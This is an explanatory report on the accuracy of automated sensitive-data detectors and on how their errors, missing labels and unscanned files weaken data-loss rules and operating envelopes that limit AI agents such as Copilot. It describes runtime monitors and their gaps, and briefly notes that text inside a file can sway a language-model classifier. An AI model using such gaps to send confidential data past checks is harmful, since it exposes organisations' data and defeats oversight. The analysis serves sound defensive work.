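# How accurately automated tools find sensitive data, and what their errors mean for limits on AI agents

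## Sensitivity labels, agent limits and measures of accuracy

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, for instance by opening files, searching a company's records and sending email. Organisations often limit their agents according to the sensitivity of the data involved. For example, a company may let its office agent summarise any internal file but not send anything confidential outside. Suppose an employee asks the agent to summarise the state of a supply contract and email the summary to the supplier. During this run (one task from start to finish, including every file the agent reads), the agent opens twelve files. Two are marked to show how confidential they are, but the other ten have no mark, so the company's rule cannot be applied to them.

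A detector has to decide whether each of those ten files is sensitive before the mail goes out. A detector is any automated tool that makes this decision, using patterns, matching, a trained classifier or a language model. Detectors make mistakes, and how useful the company's limit is depends on how many they make and of which kind.

### Labels and the rules that use them

A sensitivity label is a mark stored with a file or record that shows how confidential it is. Microsoft's example for its office software is an invented company that uses the labels Highly Confidential, Confidential, Internal, Public and Personal. In this software, a document keeps its label wherever someone stores it. A label on a whole site controls who can enter the site, but the files inside do not inherit the label.

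Microsoft's guidance for administrators describes several ways that files get labels. Users can choose a label themselves in their Office programs. The default policy gives unlabelled items the label "General \ All Employees (unrestricted)", and a site administrator can choose a different default for a particular document library. Neither default involves inspecting the contents. Automatic labelling software searches for sensitive information types (named categories such as credit card numbers, with the rules for recognising them) and applies or recommends a label. It can run inside Word or Outlook while someone is working, or in the background across stored files and mail.

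These routes can produce the same kind of label from very different evidence. A "Confidential" label on a merger plan may record its author's judgement, while a "General" label may mean only that nobody checked the file. A rule that tests only the label's name treats both labels as equally reliable.

To set up such a rule in Microsoft's system, an administrator selects the condition "Content contains > Sensitivity labels", names the labels, and chooses an action that stops the AI assistant Copilot from processing matching items. Copilot then leaves an item's contents out of its answer but may still cite the item. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* advises organisations to extend these rules to custom agents, because without them an agent processes every document that its user can open. ("DLP" is data loss prevention, meaning rules that stop sensitive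 data from leaking, and Agent 365 is Microsoft's system for managing agents.) Administrators have to include agents deliberately, because a policy that covers only users and groups leaves agents out without warning, according to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls*.

The Copilot rule acts when the assistant reads a file. The company in the example permits reading but forbids sending, so its check comes later, after the agent has written new text. Content that Copilot creates from labelled items inherits their label, but Microsoft notes that content agents create through Agent 365 does not, so a summary of a Highly Confidential file can reach the outgoing check without a label. If the original label was right, information flow control would close this gap by carrying labels from data to whatever an agent derives from it.

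### The operating envelope

The ban on sending confidential data is part of the agent's operating envelope, the stated conditions within which the agent may act without further approval. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), which proposes a method for planning agent deployments, describes an envelope as a set of permitted and prohibited actions within a given scope of accounts, data, tools and counterparties. The envelope also sets the required approvals, resource limits, and conditions for escalating to a person or withdrawing the agent's authority. In the paper's fictional example, a bank's assistant may read a client's accounts freely within its scope but needs the client's approval for each payment. The method has not yet been tested empirically.

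*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) puts the idea formally. It treats a run as a sequence of states and actions, and the run complies with the envelope only if every step meets all of these conditions:

- the action belongs to the permitted set;
- the subject matter lies within the permitted domains;
- every invariant (a property that must always hold) holds in the current state;
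- every regulatory rule holds for the state and the action taken together.

A ban on sending confidential data outside is a condition of the last kind, because it depends on both what the agent holds and what it is about to do. A single forbidden email puts the whole run outside the envelope.

The concept comes from automated driving, where engineers call it an operational design domain. The engineering society SAE International's standard vocabulary for driving automation, *J3016* (2021), defines the domain as the operating conditions for which engineers designed a driving system or feature, "including, but not limited to, environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions". For example, a vehicle may drive only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. When a vehicle leaves its domain, the fallback is for a person to take over or for the vehicle to reach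 a stable, stopped condition. The new edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), still describes Levels 3 and 4, the two below full automation, as automated driving "under defined conditions".

A list of conditions does not measure them, so in December 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed an "operating envelope specification", a structured description of the driving environment that can be used in calculations both in testing and on the road. NIST researcher Ed Griffor explained in *Operating Envelope Specification for Assessing Automated Vehicle Performance* (2022) that it goes beyond the design domain by providing a framework for measuring the vehicle's surroundings.

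*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* proposes extending the design domain to AI systems in general, arguing that most audits examine a system's general properties and ignore where people will use it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies it to agents in finance and requires a domain to specify the data, among other things. An agent that encounters a request or resource outside its domain should halt, refuse or escalate, much as a vehicle falls back.

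The parallel is weaker for errors. *J3016* allows for short lapses, so a highway feature that needs visible lane lines may continue through a brief stretch of faded ones by relying on a digital map or the vehicle ahead. The company cannot allow a similar lapse when sending, because it cannot take back what the supplier has read.

### What a check at runtime requires

Some limits are easy to check while an agent runs. A payment request includes the amount, and the recipient's address shows whether an email is going outside the organisation. Sensitivity is harder to check because it often depends on what a text means and who will read it. A condition can serve as a runtime check only if software can observe it before the action, the check is fast enough for the agent's work, and the organisation knows the check's error rate.

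To block an action, a system has to observe it before it happens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and elsewhere, describes the usual design. A "reference monitor" outside the language model compares each requested action with a policy, and permits or rejects it before it executes. The monitor can use only the information available at that point. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) that safety conditions become checkable at different stages, as the relevant information arrives. For the supplier email, the address is available as soon as the agent drafts the message, but the confidentiality of a source file is available only if the file has a label or a detector has examined its contents.

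Even when a file has a label, an AI tool may be unable to read it. Copilot used to look up labels through a file's SharePoint or OneDrive address, so DLP rules based on labels did not cover files on a user's own computer. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced that the user's own program would supply the label instead, which would extend the rules to local files.

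Looking up a stored label is faster than opening a long document and classifying it. Cuneo and colleagues ask teams to justify the delay that each additional control causes. An organisation can scan its files in advance and store the results as labels, but each label describes the file as it was on the day of the scan. The rules can also be out of date, because an updated policy takes up to four hours to reach Copilot, according to Microsoft.

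Each check gives a yes or no answer, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that a guarantee over many inputs has to be probabilistic. The error rate matters especially when a detector assigns security labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts these labels as part of the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. The detector's mistakes therefore become part of that base, and the monitor enforces a wrong label exactly as it would a right one. A company needs to know the error rate to judge how much protection the limit gives and decide where it still needs a person's approval.

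### Measures of accuracy

Suppose the company has 100,000 files, of which 4,000 (4%) are sensitive. Its detector flags 90% of the sensitive files, which gives 3,600 hits and 400 misses. It also flags 2% of the 96,000 harmless files by mistake, which gives 1,920 false alarms. In all, the detector flags 5,520 files and leaves 94,480 unflagged.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
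| Prevalence | Share of all items that are truly sensitive | 4,000 of 100,000, or 4% |
| Recall | Share of truly sensitive items that the detector flags | 3,600 of 4,000, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that the detector flags | 1,920 of 96,000, or 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly sensitive | 3,600 of 5,520, or 65% |
| Residual rate | Share of unflagged items that are in fact sensitive | 400 of 94,480, or 0.42% |
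| Coverage | Share of data, file formats and kinds of sensitivity that the detector can examine at all | Assumed complete |

Even with a false-positive rate of 2%, about one flag in three is a false alarm, because harmless files outnumber sensitive ones by 24 to 1. If the agent stops at every flagged file, these false alarms prevent it from doing work it could have done safely. The residual rate measures the risk from missed sensitive files, and here about one in 236 of the files that the agent is allowed to treat as harmless is sensitive.

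Both figures change with prevalence, even when the detector stays the same. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

residual rate = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

This detector's precision falls to 31% and its residual rate to 0.10% in a marketing archive where 1% of files are sensitive. In a legal department where 20% are sensitive, precision rises to 92%, but the residual rate also rises to 2.5%, meaning that one unflagged file in 40 is sensitive. Precision in one collection is therefore a poor guide to precision in another unless the prevalence of sensitive files in both is known. Recall and the false-positive rate transfer better, though they also change when the files are of a different kind.

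Two common summary scores hide these differences. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 97.7% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 96%. The F1 score, which many benchmarks report, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and is 76% here. It weights the two equally, although a leaked contract and a needless pause seldom harm a company equally.

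Coverage must be measured separately because a test on readable files does not reveal it. If the detector can open only 80% of the files, and the rest are sensitive just as often, it finds 2,880 of the 4,000 sensitive files. Its recall over the whole collection is then 72%, while a test on the files it can open still yields 90%. Such gaps are common. Microsoft states that its Copilot rules check the text a user types into a prompt but cannot scan a file that the user uploads with it. A detector may also be able to read a file but have no category for what makes it sensitive. For example, a tool that looks for card numbers would miss a merger plan.

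An accuracy score depends on what the test counts. Some tests count entities, such as each name or account number in a text, while others count table columns or whole files. Suppose a contract contains ten personal details and a detector finds nine. Recall is 90% per entity, but 100% per file if one find is enough to flag the file. This result is good enough for an agent that must withhold the contract, but not for one that must remove every personal detail before sending it.

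A detector that rarely flags harmless words can still flag many harmless files. If it wrongly flags one harmless word in 10,000, its errors are independent, and one flagged word is enough to flag a file, it will flag about 9.5% of harmless files that are 1,000 words long. Tests that score detectors entity by entity often give no false-positive rate, because nobody can say how many harmless stretches of text a document contains.

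A detector that classifies columns gives one label to all the cells in a column. If it misses one of two sensitive columns, its recall is 50%, whether the missed column holds the details of twenty customers or two million. If only a few cells in a column of free-text notes contain account numbers, the result depends on how many cells the detector samples and how many matches it needs to flag the column. To use any of these scores in the 100,000-file calculation, the company would first have to measure how often the same detector is right about whole files.

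## How detectors decide that data is sensitive

Some detectors search a file for a type of value, such as a card number or a person's name. Others classify a passage or a whole document, for example as a legal contract. In the supply-contract example, a search for values may find a bank account number in one of the ten unlabelled files, but it will miss a negotiated price, which is confidential only because of the document it appears in.

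Large products offer several methods. In September 2026, Microsoft listed sensitive information types, exact data match, document fingerprinting and trainable classifiers among the methods in Purview, its data protection product. Word taggers and prompted language models are also available separately.

| Family | Evidence it uses | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | Characters, a checksum and nearby words | A value |
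| Exact match | Coded copies of the company's own records | A value |
| Word tagger | Each word in its context | A value |
| Form fingerprint | The fixed wording of a template | A document |
| Trained classifier | Features learned from sample documents | A document |
| Prompted language model | The text and a definition written in words | Either |

### Pattern matchers

A pattern matcher usually starts with a regular expression, a formula that describes a sequence of characters. In `\d{6}`, for example, `\d` stands for any digit and `{6}` means six in a row. Microsoft's *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching* warns that this formula also matches six digits inside a longer number, and suggests `\b\d{6}\b`, which requires a word boundary at each end.

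Microsoft Purview has more than 300 built-in sensitive information types, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Test a File Against DLP Sensitive Information Types* (2026). Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* explains that each type has a primary element, the value to be detected, and may have supporting elements, such as a keyword that has to appear within a set distance of it. More supporting evidence gives a higher confidence level.

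The rule for card numbers shows how these parts work together. Microsoft's *Credit card number*, as it stood in 2024, gives the full rule, and Microsoft provides a sample text elsewhere: "Credit card information Visa: 4485 3647 3952 7352".

Purview first looks for a pattern of 14 to 19 digits, with or without spaces, in the format of a major card brand. The sample has 16 digits and starts with 4, as Visa numbers do.

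The detector then runs a checksum called the Luhn test, which card issuers use to catch typing errors. The last digit of a card number is a check digit that the issuer calculates from the others. To test a 16-digit number, the detector doubles every second digit, starting with the first, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the unchanged digits, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

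| Group | After doubling the first and third digits | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 4 8 5 | 8, 4, 16 − 9 = 7, 5 | 24 |
| 3 6 4 7 | 6, 6, 8, 7 | 27 |
| 3 9 5 2 | 6, 9, 10 − 9 = 1, 2 | 18 |
| 7 3 5 2 | 14 − 9 = 5, 3, 10 − 9 = 1, 2 | 11 |
| Total | | 80 |

The total is 80, so the number passes. Purview then searches the 300 characters around it for a listed keyword or an expiry date. "Credit card" and "Visa" are both on the list, so the match gets high confidence (85). The same number without a keyword or expiry date nearby would get low confidence (65).

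A harmless number can pass all these steps. Whatever the first 15 digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits satisfies the Luhn test. If a courier issued tracking numbers from 4485 3647 3952 7350 to 4485 3647 3952 7359, the one ending in 2 would pass. If it issued 10,000 consecutive numbers in the same format, about 1,000 of them would pass.

The keywords are supposed to separate these numbers from real card numbers, but the 2024 list includes "transaction number" and "reference number". According to Microsoft's *Sensitive information type functions*, the check for an expiry date also accepts any month and year in a common format, such as "Jan 2010". So a tracking number on an invoice can easily get high confidence.

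harish93 (2025), in *Microsoft Default Credit Card Number is not working effectively*, complained on Microsoft's forum that the rule flagged transaction numbers, tracking IDs, receipt numbers and even Microsoft's own support tickets. One reply recommended requiring high confidence, which would not help where the nearby words are on the list. A single complaint gives no error rate, but these are the errors that the rule's design makes likely. Microsoft seems to have revised the rule since 2024, because a 2026 test by Office 365 for IT Pros produced medium-confidence card matches, a level that the older rule did not have. The file in that test was a handbook chapter about data loss prevention, so its card numbers were presumably only examples.

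A real card number can also fail the Luhn test. Microsoft Excel keeps only 15 significant digits, so if a clerk types the sample into a cell as an ordinary number, its last digit becomes 0. The total is then 78, and the number fails. The card is still exposed, because anyone can work out the check digit from the other 15 digits. A mistyped digit or a scanning error also makes a real number fail.

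Many types of value have no checksum. Argentina's national identity number has eight digits separated by periods, as in 12.345.678, which is also how Argentines write a sum of about 12 million. Purview's rule for the identity number depends on a nearby keyword and never gives more than medium confidence. Dates of birth are even harder to detect, and Microsoft's *Configure pattern-based sensitive data detection* warns that a bare date pattern matches email headers and timestamps.

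### Exact matching against company records

Exact matching finds only the numbers of the company's actual customers, while a pattern matches anything that looks like a customer's number. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes how a company exports a table of records and converts each value into a hash, a code that is easy to calculate from the value but impractical to reverse. The company adds random characters, called a salt, before hashing to make the codes harder to guess, and uploads only the hashes. The table can hold up to 100 million rows, and the company can refresh it daily.

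When Purview scans a file, it first uses an ordinary sensitive information type to pick out candidates. It then hashes each candidate and looks for the same hash in the table. In Microsoft's example, one row contains the social security number 987-65-4320, the name Isaiah Langer and a date of birth. If that number appears in a file, Purview searches nearby for the name and date from the same row, and assigns the match a higher confidence level if it finds them.

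False alarms are rare because a random number seldom matches a real record. Short values are the exception, since a four-digit staff number may also be a year or room number.

Missed values are more likely. Customers who joined after the last refresh are not in the table, and neither are a supplier's employees. Exact matching also misses every value that the initial pattern misses. The same phone number written in two ways, such as +11234567890 and +1 123-456-7890, produces different hashes unless the administrator sets Purview to ignore punctuation.

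Microsoft warns that if the initial pattern is loose enough to pick out every full name or street address, the number of lookups can cause delays and timeouts, and Purview then misses real matches.

### Models that tag each word

Names and addresses have no checksum, and no company has a list of everyone its files might mention. Detectors can instead find them with a word tagger, a model that uses the surrounding text to decide whether each word belongs to a sensitive value. OpenAI (2026) released one such model, Privacy Filter, in April for anyone to download. It has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 50 million for any one piece of text. It can run on a laptop, so a company can check files without sending them elsewhere.

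OpenAI adapted a small language model, originally trained to predict the next word, to read context on both sides and assign tags. It trained this tagger on public and synthetic text. Where the public data lacked labels, a larger OpenAI model added them, so the training data may contain some of that model's mistakes.

Privacy Filter looks for eight categories: private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It tags tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each category has four tags, which show whether a token begins a value, continues it, ends it or forms the whole value. One background tag covers everything else, for a total of 33 tags.

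The model processes the text in eight layers. In each layer, a token can draw on up to 128 tokens on either side. The model then calculates the probability of each of the 33 tags for every token, and Viterbi decoding chooses the best sequence that obeys the rules about which tags can follow which. For example, a tag that begins a name must be followed by one that continues or ends it.

Take OpenAI's example "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." and suppose that each name is one token. The model gives "Ben" a 60% chance of beginning a name, 30% of being a complete name and 10% of being background. It gives "Morgan" a 50% chance of being background and 45% of ending a name. Choosing the likeliest tag for each word separately would produce a name that begins but never ends. The decoder compares whole sequences instead:

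- "Ben Morgan" as one name: 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27
- "Ben" as a complete name and "Morgan" as background: 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15
- both words as background: 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

It therefore marks "Ben Morgan" as one name. (The real decoder also applies adjustable weights to the steps between tags.)

The tagger depends on context, so it does worse with little of it. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, it found 92% of phone numbers that came after a clue such as "my home landline number", but only 32% of those with no clue. A clue may also help less when it is far from the data. The tagger accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, but when a text defined a code word for an account number and gave the number later, recall fell as the distance between them grew.

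OpenAI also warns that the model can miss uncommon names, initials and new password formats, and can wrongly flag public organisations and sample credentials. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) reports that, in a test on 100 synthetic documents, dates caused 44.5% of the model's false alarms and non-English addresses were the largest group of misses.

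The categories limit what the tagger can protect. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter shows a business email in which the model masks a product's launch date as a private date and a project file number as an account number. OpenAI defines a private date as one that identifies a private person, which a launch date does not. The masked email still reveals that the company has revised its timeline for a rollout in the second quarter, because business plans are not among the model's eight categories. A company that wants different categories has to train the model further on its own examples.

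### Fingerprints of standard forms

A fingerprint identifies a document by the wording of the form it came from. To create one, an administrator uploads an empty form, such as a patent application with headings for the title, inventors and description. Microsoft Purview converts the form's text into a hash and does not keep the original. It then looks for files that contain enough of the form's wording, and the administrator can set the required percentage between 30% and 90%.

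Fingerprinting can recognise a completed patent form, but it doesn't use the answers, so a blank form can match as well as a completed one. An exact setting accepts only files whose text is identical to that of the fingerprinted document. If that document is an empty form, the setting finds blank copies and misses every completed one. It suits a finished document, such as a price list, that people might copy unchanged.

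Fingerprints miss sensitive text when it appears outside the original form. If an agent summarises a patent application in an email, the email can describe the invention without the headings and instructions that the fingerprint matches. Microsoft's fingerprinting also excludes password-protected files, files that contain only images and files larger than 4 MB.

### Classifiers trained on sample documents

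Contracts and strategy papers often follow no template. For these, Purview offers trainable classifiers. According to Microsoft's *Trainable Classifiers*, they identify an item by what it is rather than by particular elements in it. Microsoft supplies some ready-made classifiers, and a company can train its own.

Microsoft's *Create a custom trainable classifier* describes training a classifier on 50 to 500 documents that belong to a category and 150 to 1,500 that do not. The software learns which features separate the two sets, then predicts whether other documents belong to the category. Staff check these predictions before publishing the classifier, which then sorts their company's files and email.

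A classifier's errors depend largely on the samples used to train it. If every sample contract comes from one supplier, the classifier may learn that supplier's name and layout and miss contracts from others. If the counterexamples are all menus and newsletters, it may flag anything written in legal language. Microsoft's *Use trainable classifiers for complex content* therefore recommends including documents that an earlier classifier flagged by mistake. A company cannot retrain a published classifier, so it has to build a new one when its business changes. Custom classifiers work only in English, and no classifier can read encrypted files.

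Knowing a document's category may not be enough to tell whether it is sensitive. Microsoft suggests that a company might train a classifier to recognise "strategic business documents", with press releases and merger deals as examples. Companies publish press releases but keep merger deals secret, so a rule that treated the whole category as confidential would be wrong about many files, even if the classifier recognised the category perfectly.

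Microsoft recommends custom classifiers for contracts, but for project data it prefers the default label of the library where the file is stored, which doesn't require a detector.

### Language models prompted to judge a passage

A company can also describe in ordinary words what it considers sensitive and ask a general language model to apply the description. For instance, the prompt might define a passage as confidential if it reveals a price the company has not published. This method needs no training samples, and the company can change its policy by editing a sentence.

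The same kind of model can search for values. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to list all the personal data in a text as exact strings. A program then searched the original text for each string. This step can lose a correct finding. For example, if the text has "Emily  Ross" with two spaces and the model returns the name with one, an exact search finds nothing. Uppala found that GPT-4o picked up personal details in medical text outside Privacy Filter's eight categories but did worse on highly structured text. He attributes the weaker results on structured text to inexact boundaries but did not test this explanation.

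OpenAI used a language model, GPT-5.4, to check the labels in a benchmark for Privacy Filter. When the filter flagged something that the benchmark had not labelled, the model read the whole example and decided whether a label was missing. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. OpenAI then asked the model to examine labelled items that the filter had not flagged. The reviewers agreed with only 85% of those decisions, so OpenAI did not use them. The same model can therefore be much more reliable on one question about sensitivity than on a similar one.

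Judging a whole passage can also require facts that the passage does not contain. A model reading a merger plan cannot tell from the text alone whether the companies have already announced the deal. A vague definition of "sensitive" leads to inconsistent answers. A sentence in the file such as "this document is approved for publication" may also influence the model's answer, whether or not it is true. Reading a file this way takes more computation than tagging it, because the model generates its answer one token at a time, while Privacy Filter labels all the tokens in one pass.

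### Confidence thresholds

Most detectors produce some measure of how strong the evidence is, and the company chooses how much it needs before it flags a file. This threshold trades recall against precision. Suppose a company has 200 files with real card numbers, 150 of which also contain a listed keyword near the number. Another 1,000 files contain a harmless number that passes the Luhn test, and 100 of these have a listed keyword nearby. Under the 2024 rule, the two confidence levels give these results:

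| Minimum confidence | Files flagged | Files with real cards | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,200 | 200 | 100% | 17% |
| High | 250 | 150 | 75% | 60% |

Purview has low, medium and high confidence levels, with values of 65, 75 and 85. A policy set to low also returns the medium and high matches. Whoever writes the rule assigns a value to a certain combination of evidence, so the value does not measure how often a match is right. In the example, only 60% of the matches at 85 are real cards.

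Purview policies also set a minimum number of matches. Microsoft suggests five to ten for high-confidence patterns and 20 or more for low-confidence ones. The minimum reduces false alarms from files that contain a stray number, but a rule that needs ten matches lets an agent send a file with nine real card numbers.

Google's equivalent product, Sensitive Data Protection, gives each finding one of five likelihoods, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". According to Google Cloud's *Match likelihood*, the likelihood depends on signals such as a passing checksum, distinctive formatting and contextual clues. By default, the product returns findings rated "possible" or higher. Google describes a "possible" finding as one with some signals, which may include a checksum, but no strong context. A bare card number would probably fit this description, so Google's product would return it by default,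 while a Purview policy set to high confidence would not.

Google Cloud also allows a different minimum for each type of data, so a company can accept more false alarms for names without accepting more for card numbers. Cisco Umbrella's *Credit Card Number* lists three settings for card numbers in Cisco's web security service. The lenient one requires a Luhn check but no nearby keyword, and the default is strict. Two companies using different products on their default settings may therefore get quite different results from the same files.

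Other families of detectors offer the same choice in different ways. For fingerprints, the threshold is the share of matching text, and Microsoft gives 50%, 70% and 90% as example values for low, medium and high. Privacy Filter's users can adjust the weights in its decoder so that it starts and extends masks more readily, which raises recall, or less readily, which raises precision. A prompted language model has no such setting unless the company prompts it to give a graded answer. The company then has to test what each grade means in practice.

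A threshold affects only the candidates a detector has already found. Microsoft says that low and medium confidence produce "few to zero false negatives", but this can apply only to values that fit the pattern. The card number that Excel altered fails the checksum, so it gets no confidence level and is not flagged even at the lowest setting.

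## Records from deployed systems: how much data is labelled and scanned

A detector's settings have no effect on files it never scans. Only records from deployed systems can show how common unscanned files are and how many scanned files carry a label. The available figures come mainly from companies that sell detectors, so their counting methods matter.

### Labels on sensitive data

Cyera, a data security company, has assessed the Microsoft 365 systems of hundreds of large organisations. Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026) gives these results:

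- 97% of sensitive data has no sensitivity label.
- 83% of existing labels are wrong or too low.
- About 40% of the file types that large organisations use cannot carry a label. They include CSV tables, ZIP archives, images and program code.
- In a typical organisation, every employee can open more than 23,000 sensitive files.

If the first figure is right, a rule that relies on labels misses nearly all the data it should cover. In the earlier example, only 120 of the company's 4,000 sensitive files would have a label.

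Cyera uses its own detector to identify sensitive data, so the detector's errors affect the figure. If it performed like the detector in the earlier example, 3,600 of every 5,520 flagged files would be truly sensitive. If 3% of the flagged files had labels, that would be 166 files, or at most 4.6% of the truly sensitive ones. False alarms could explain the result only if the detector were very poor, because about 94% of its flags would have to be false alarms for half of the truly sensitive files to have labels.

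Missed files could distort the figure more, because the count leaves them out. For example, a search for card numbers would miss merger plans, which staff may have labelled by hand. If the detector missed one sensitive file in five, and staff had labelled half of the missed files, the true unlabelled share would be 88%. Most of the sensitive data would still be unlabelled, so the broad finding is more believable than the exact percentage.

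The figure for wrong labels is less reliable. Cyera counts every disagreement between a label and its software as a labelling mistake, although the label may reflect something its author knew that isn't in the text. The figure also combines labels that are too low with labels that are wrong in some other way, and Cyera does not say how many fall into each group. This matters because a label that is too low lets an agent send a file it should hold back, while one that is too high stops it from doing permitted work.

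A second Cyera publication, *Why Data Security Will Make or Break Copilot Success*, repeats the 97% and 83% figures but adds one that is hard to reconcile with them, that 3.2% of sensitive files have accurate labels. Out of 10,000 sensitive files, the 97% figure leaves 300 with any label. If 83% of those labels were wrong, 51 files, or about 0.5%, would have an accurate one. The 3.2% figure implies 320 accurately labelled files. The 83% may include labels on files that Cyera does not consider sensitive, or some of the figures may count files while others count amounts of data. A label rule would protect very little in either case, but these percentages are too inconsistent to use in a finer calculation.

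The 40% is a share of file types, not of files. An organisation might use fifty formats and still keep most of its documents in Word, Excel and PDF. Cyera's announcement later refers to "the 40% of files that labels can never reach", which is a different and much larger claim.

Cyera's sample may not be typical either. The company offers the assessment free to organisations that use or plan to use Microsoft's Copilot, and those that accept may already suspect a problem. Cyera also gains customers when the reported gap is large. It is connected to Microsoft's system, as Microsoft (2025) names it among the partners that supply information to Purview.

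### What Copilot reached

Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025). The figure comes from Concentric AI, another data security company, and is an average across its own customers in technology, healthcare, government, finance and other industries.

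The same article gives an average of just over 3,000 Copilot interactions per organisation. If both numbers cover the same period, Copilot accessed an average of about 1,000 confidential records per interaction. That would be surprising if a record meant a document, but not if it meant a row in a customer table, since one spreadsheet can hold thousands of rows. The count may also include records that Copilot could have opened but did not. TechRadar's headline says that Copilot "has access to" the records, while its text says that Copilot accessed them. The count is therefore poor evidence of how many confidential documents an assistant reads in daily use.

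Concentric AI also reported on the data that employees, and so their assistants, can open. On average, 57% of the data shared organisation-wide contained privileged information, and in finance and healthcare close to 70% did. About two million critical business records per organisation had no access restrictions.

These shares are far above the 4% prevalence in the earlier example, probably in part because of how "privileged" is defined. If a broad definition counted 57% of files as sensitive, about seven of every twelve shared files an agent opened would be sensitive, and a rule that stopped it at each one would leave it only about five to use.

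Neither company describes an independent count, in which people would read a random sample of files and compare their judgements with the labels. Microsoft stores its customers' files and labels, so it is well placed to publish at least the share of files with a label. Its announcements for Ignite, its November 2026 conference, give figures for growth and capacity instead. Microsoft says in its *information protection and governance* pages that AI creates and changes data faster than current methods can classify and label it. This supports the direction of Cyera's finding but doesn't confirm its size, and Microsoft, like Cyera, was presenting products that address the problem.

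### Which files Purview has examined

Microsoft Purview can classify a file as sensitive even if it has no label, and rules can then use that result. *Microsoft Purview as a pipeline* (Lázaro, 2026) describes a series of layers, each of which depends on the output of the one below. If a file never passes through the first layer, the later layers have no output to use for that file.

Lázaro explains that Office programs and employees' computers classify content locally, while Purview checks email in transit. Microsoft's servers check files in SharePoint and OneDrive, the company's online storage services, in near real time, so a new or edited file should have an up-to-date result fairly soon.

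Old files are the main gap. Purview classifies content when someone creates, opens or shares it, so it may never have examined a contract that nobody has opened or shared since before the company bought the software. AI tools can still find and read that contract. Microsoft warns that protection policies "have nothing to act on" if such files are unclassified. Concentric AI's customers held an average of nearly seven million records more than ten years old, which suggests the gap could be large, although some of those files may still be in use.

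In 2025 Microsoft introduced a scan in Purview that administrators can start to classify older content. The scan uses only the detectors that exist when it runs, so a file's classification can become out of date even if the file doesn't change. Suppose a company scans its archive in March and defines a new sensitive information type for its project codes in June. Purview will look for the codes in files that people create or open from then on, but the rest of the archive will keep its March results.

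Microsoft plans to offer a recurring refresh in public preview from January 2027. After a first full scan, Purview would reclassify existing files whenever Microsoft improves a built-in type or a customer changes one of its own. Microsoft intends to include the first scan and two refreshes in its E5 licence, an upper-tier subscription. A customer that changes its types often may need more than two refreshes.

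Microsoft is also revising its built-in types, starting with more than 100 of the most widely used ones, so there will be much to refresh. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Hoitingh, 2026) advises companies to test their policies again, because the new versions will change what those policies match and could cause unexpected blocks or gaps. The revision will also affect statistics like Cyera's if they come from Purview's results, because the number of "sensitive" files can rise or fall suddenly even when the files haven't changed.

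Labelling is a separate step with its own limits. Purview can now automatically label up to 500,000 SharePoint and OneDrive files per organisation per day, up from 100,000. At that rate, labelling 20 million files would take 40 days. An administrator can first run a simulation to see which files a policy would label. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026) notes that simulations now cover up to 20 million files but may take up to 24 hours. These limits affect large archives more than daily work, but an agent can read an archive on the day a company switches the agent on, so it may read files that have not yet been labelled.

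File formats limit labelling and classification differently. According to Cyera, a CSV file of customer details cannot carry a label, but it is plain text, which is among the easiest formats for a detector to read. A scanned contract saved as an image is harder, because software must first extract the words. Purview's trainable classifiers cannot read encrypted files, as the previous section explained. Parts of Purview's protection had not covered old Office formats, and Hoitingh reported in November 2026 that Microsoft was only then adding them to automatic labelling. A single coverage percentage would hide these differences, because a detector may still be able to read a file that cannot hold a label.

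### Rules for files without a label

More and more agents depend on these classifications. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered over 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May 2026. In a September roadmap entry, Microsoft (2026) extended its Copilot rules to Cowork, its assistant that carries out tasks for office workers. These rules act on labels and on the text of prompts, so they do not block an unlabelled file because of its contents.

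Even some labelled items fall outside the rules. Microsoft (2025) extended the label rule for Copilot to emails, but only to those dated 1 January 2025 or later. A confidential email from 2024 could therefore have the right label and still be available to Copilot.

WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reported on 3 December that Microsoft plans a new Purview rule to exclude sensitive files and emails from Cowork's answers even if they have no label. It gave an estimated date of January 2027 for both the preview and the general release. Microsoft's Ignite announcements describe a matching rule for Copilot, with a preview in the same month. Hoitingh recommends treating such dates as planning signals, not commitments.

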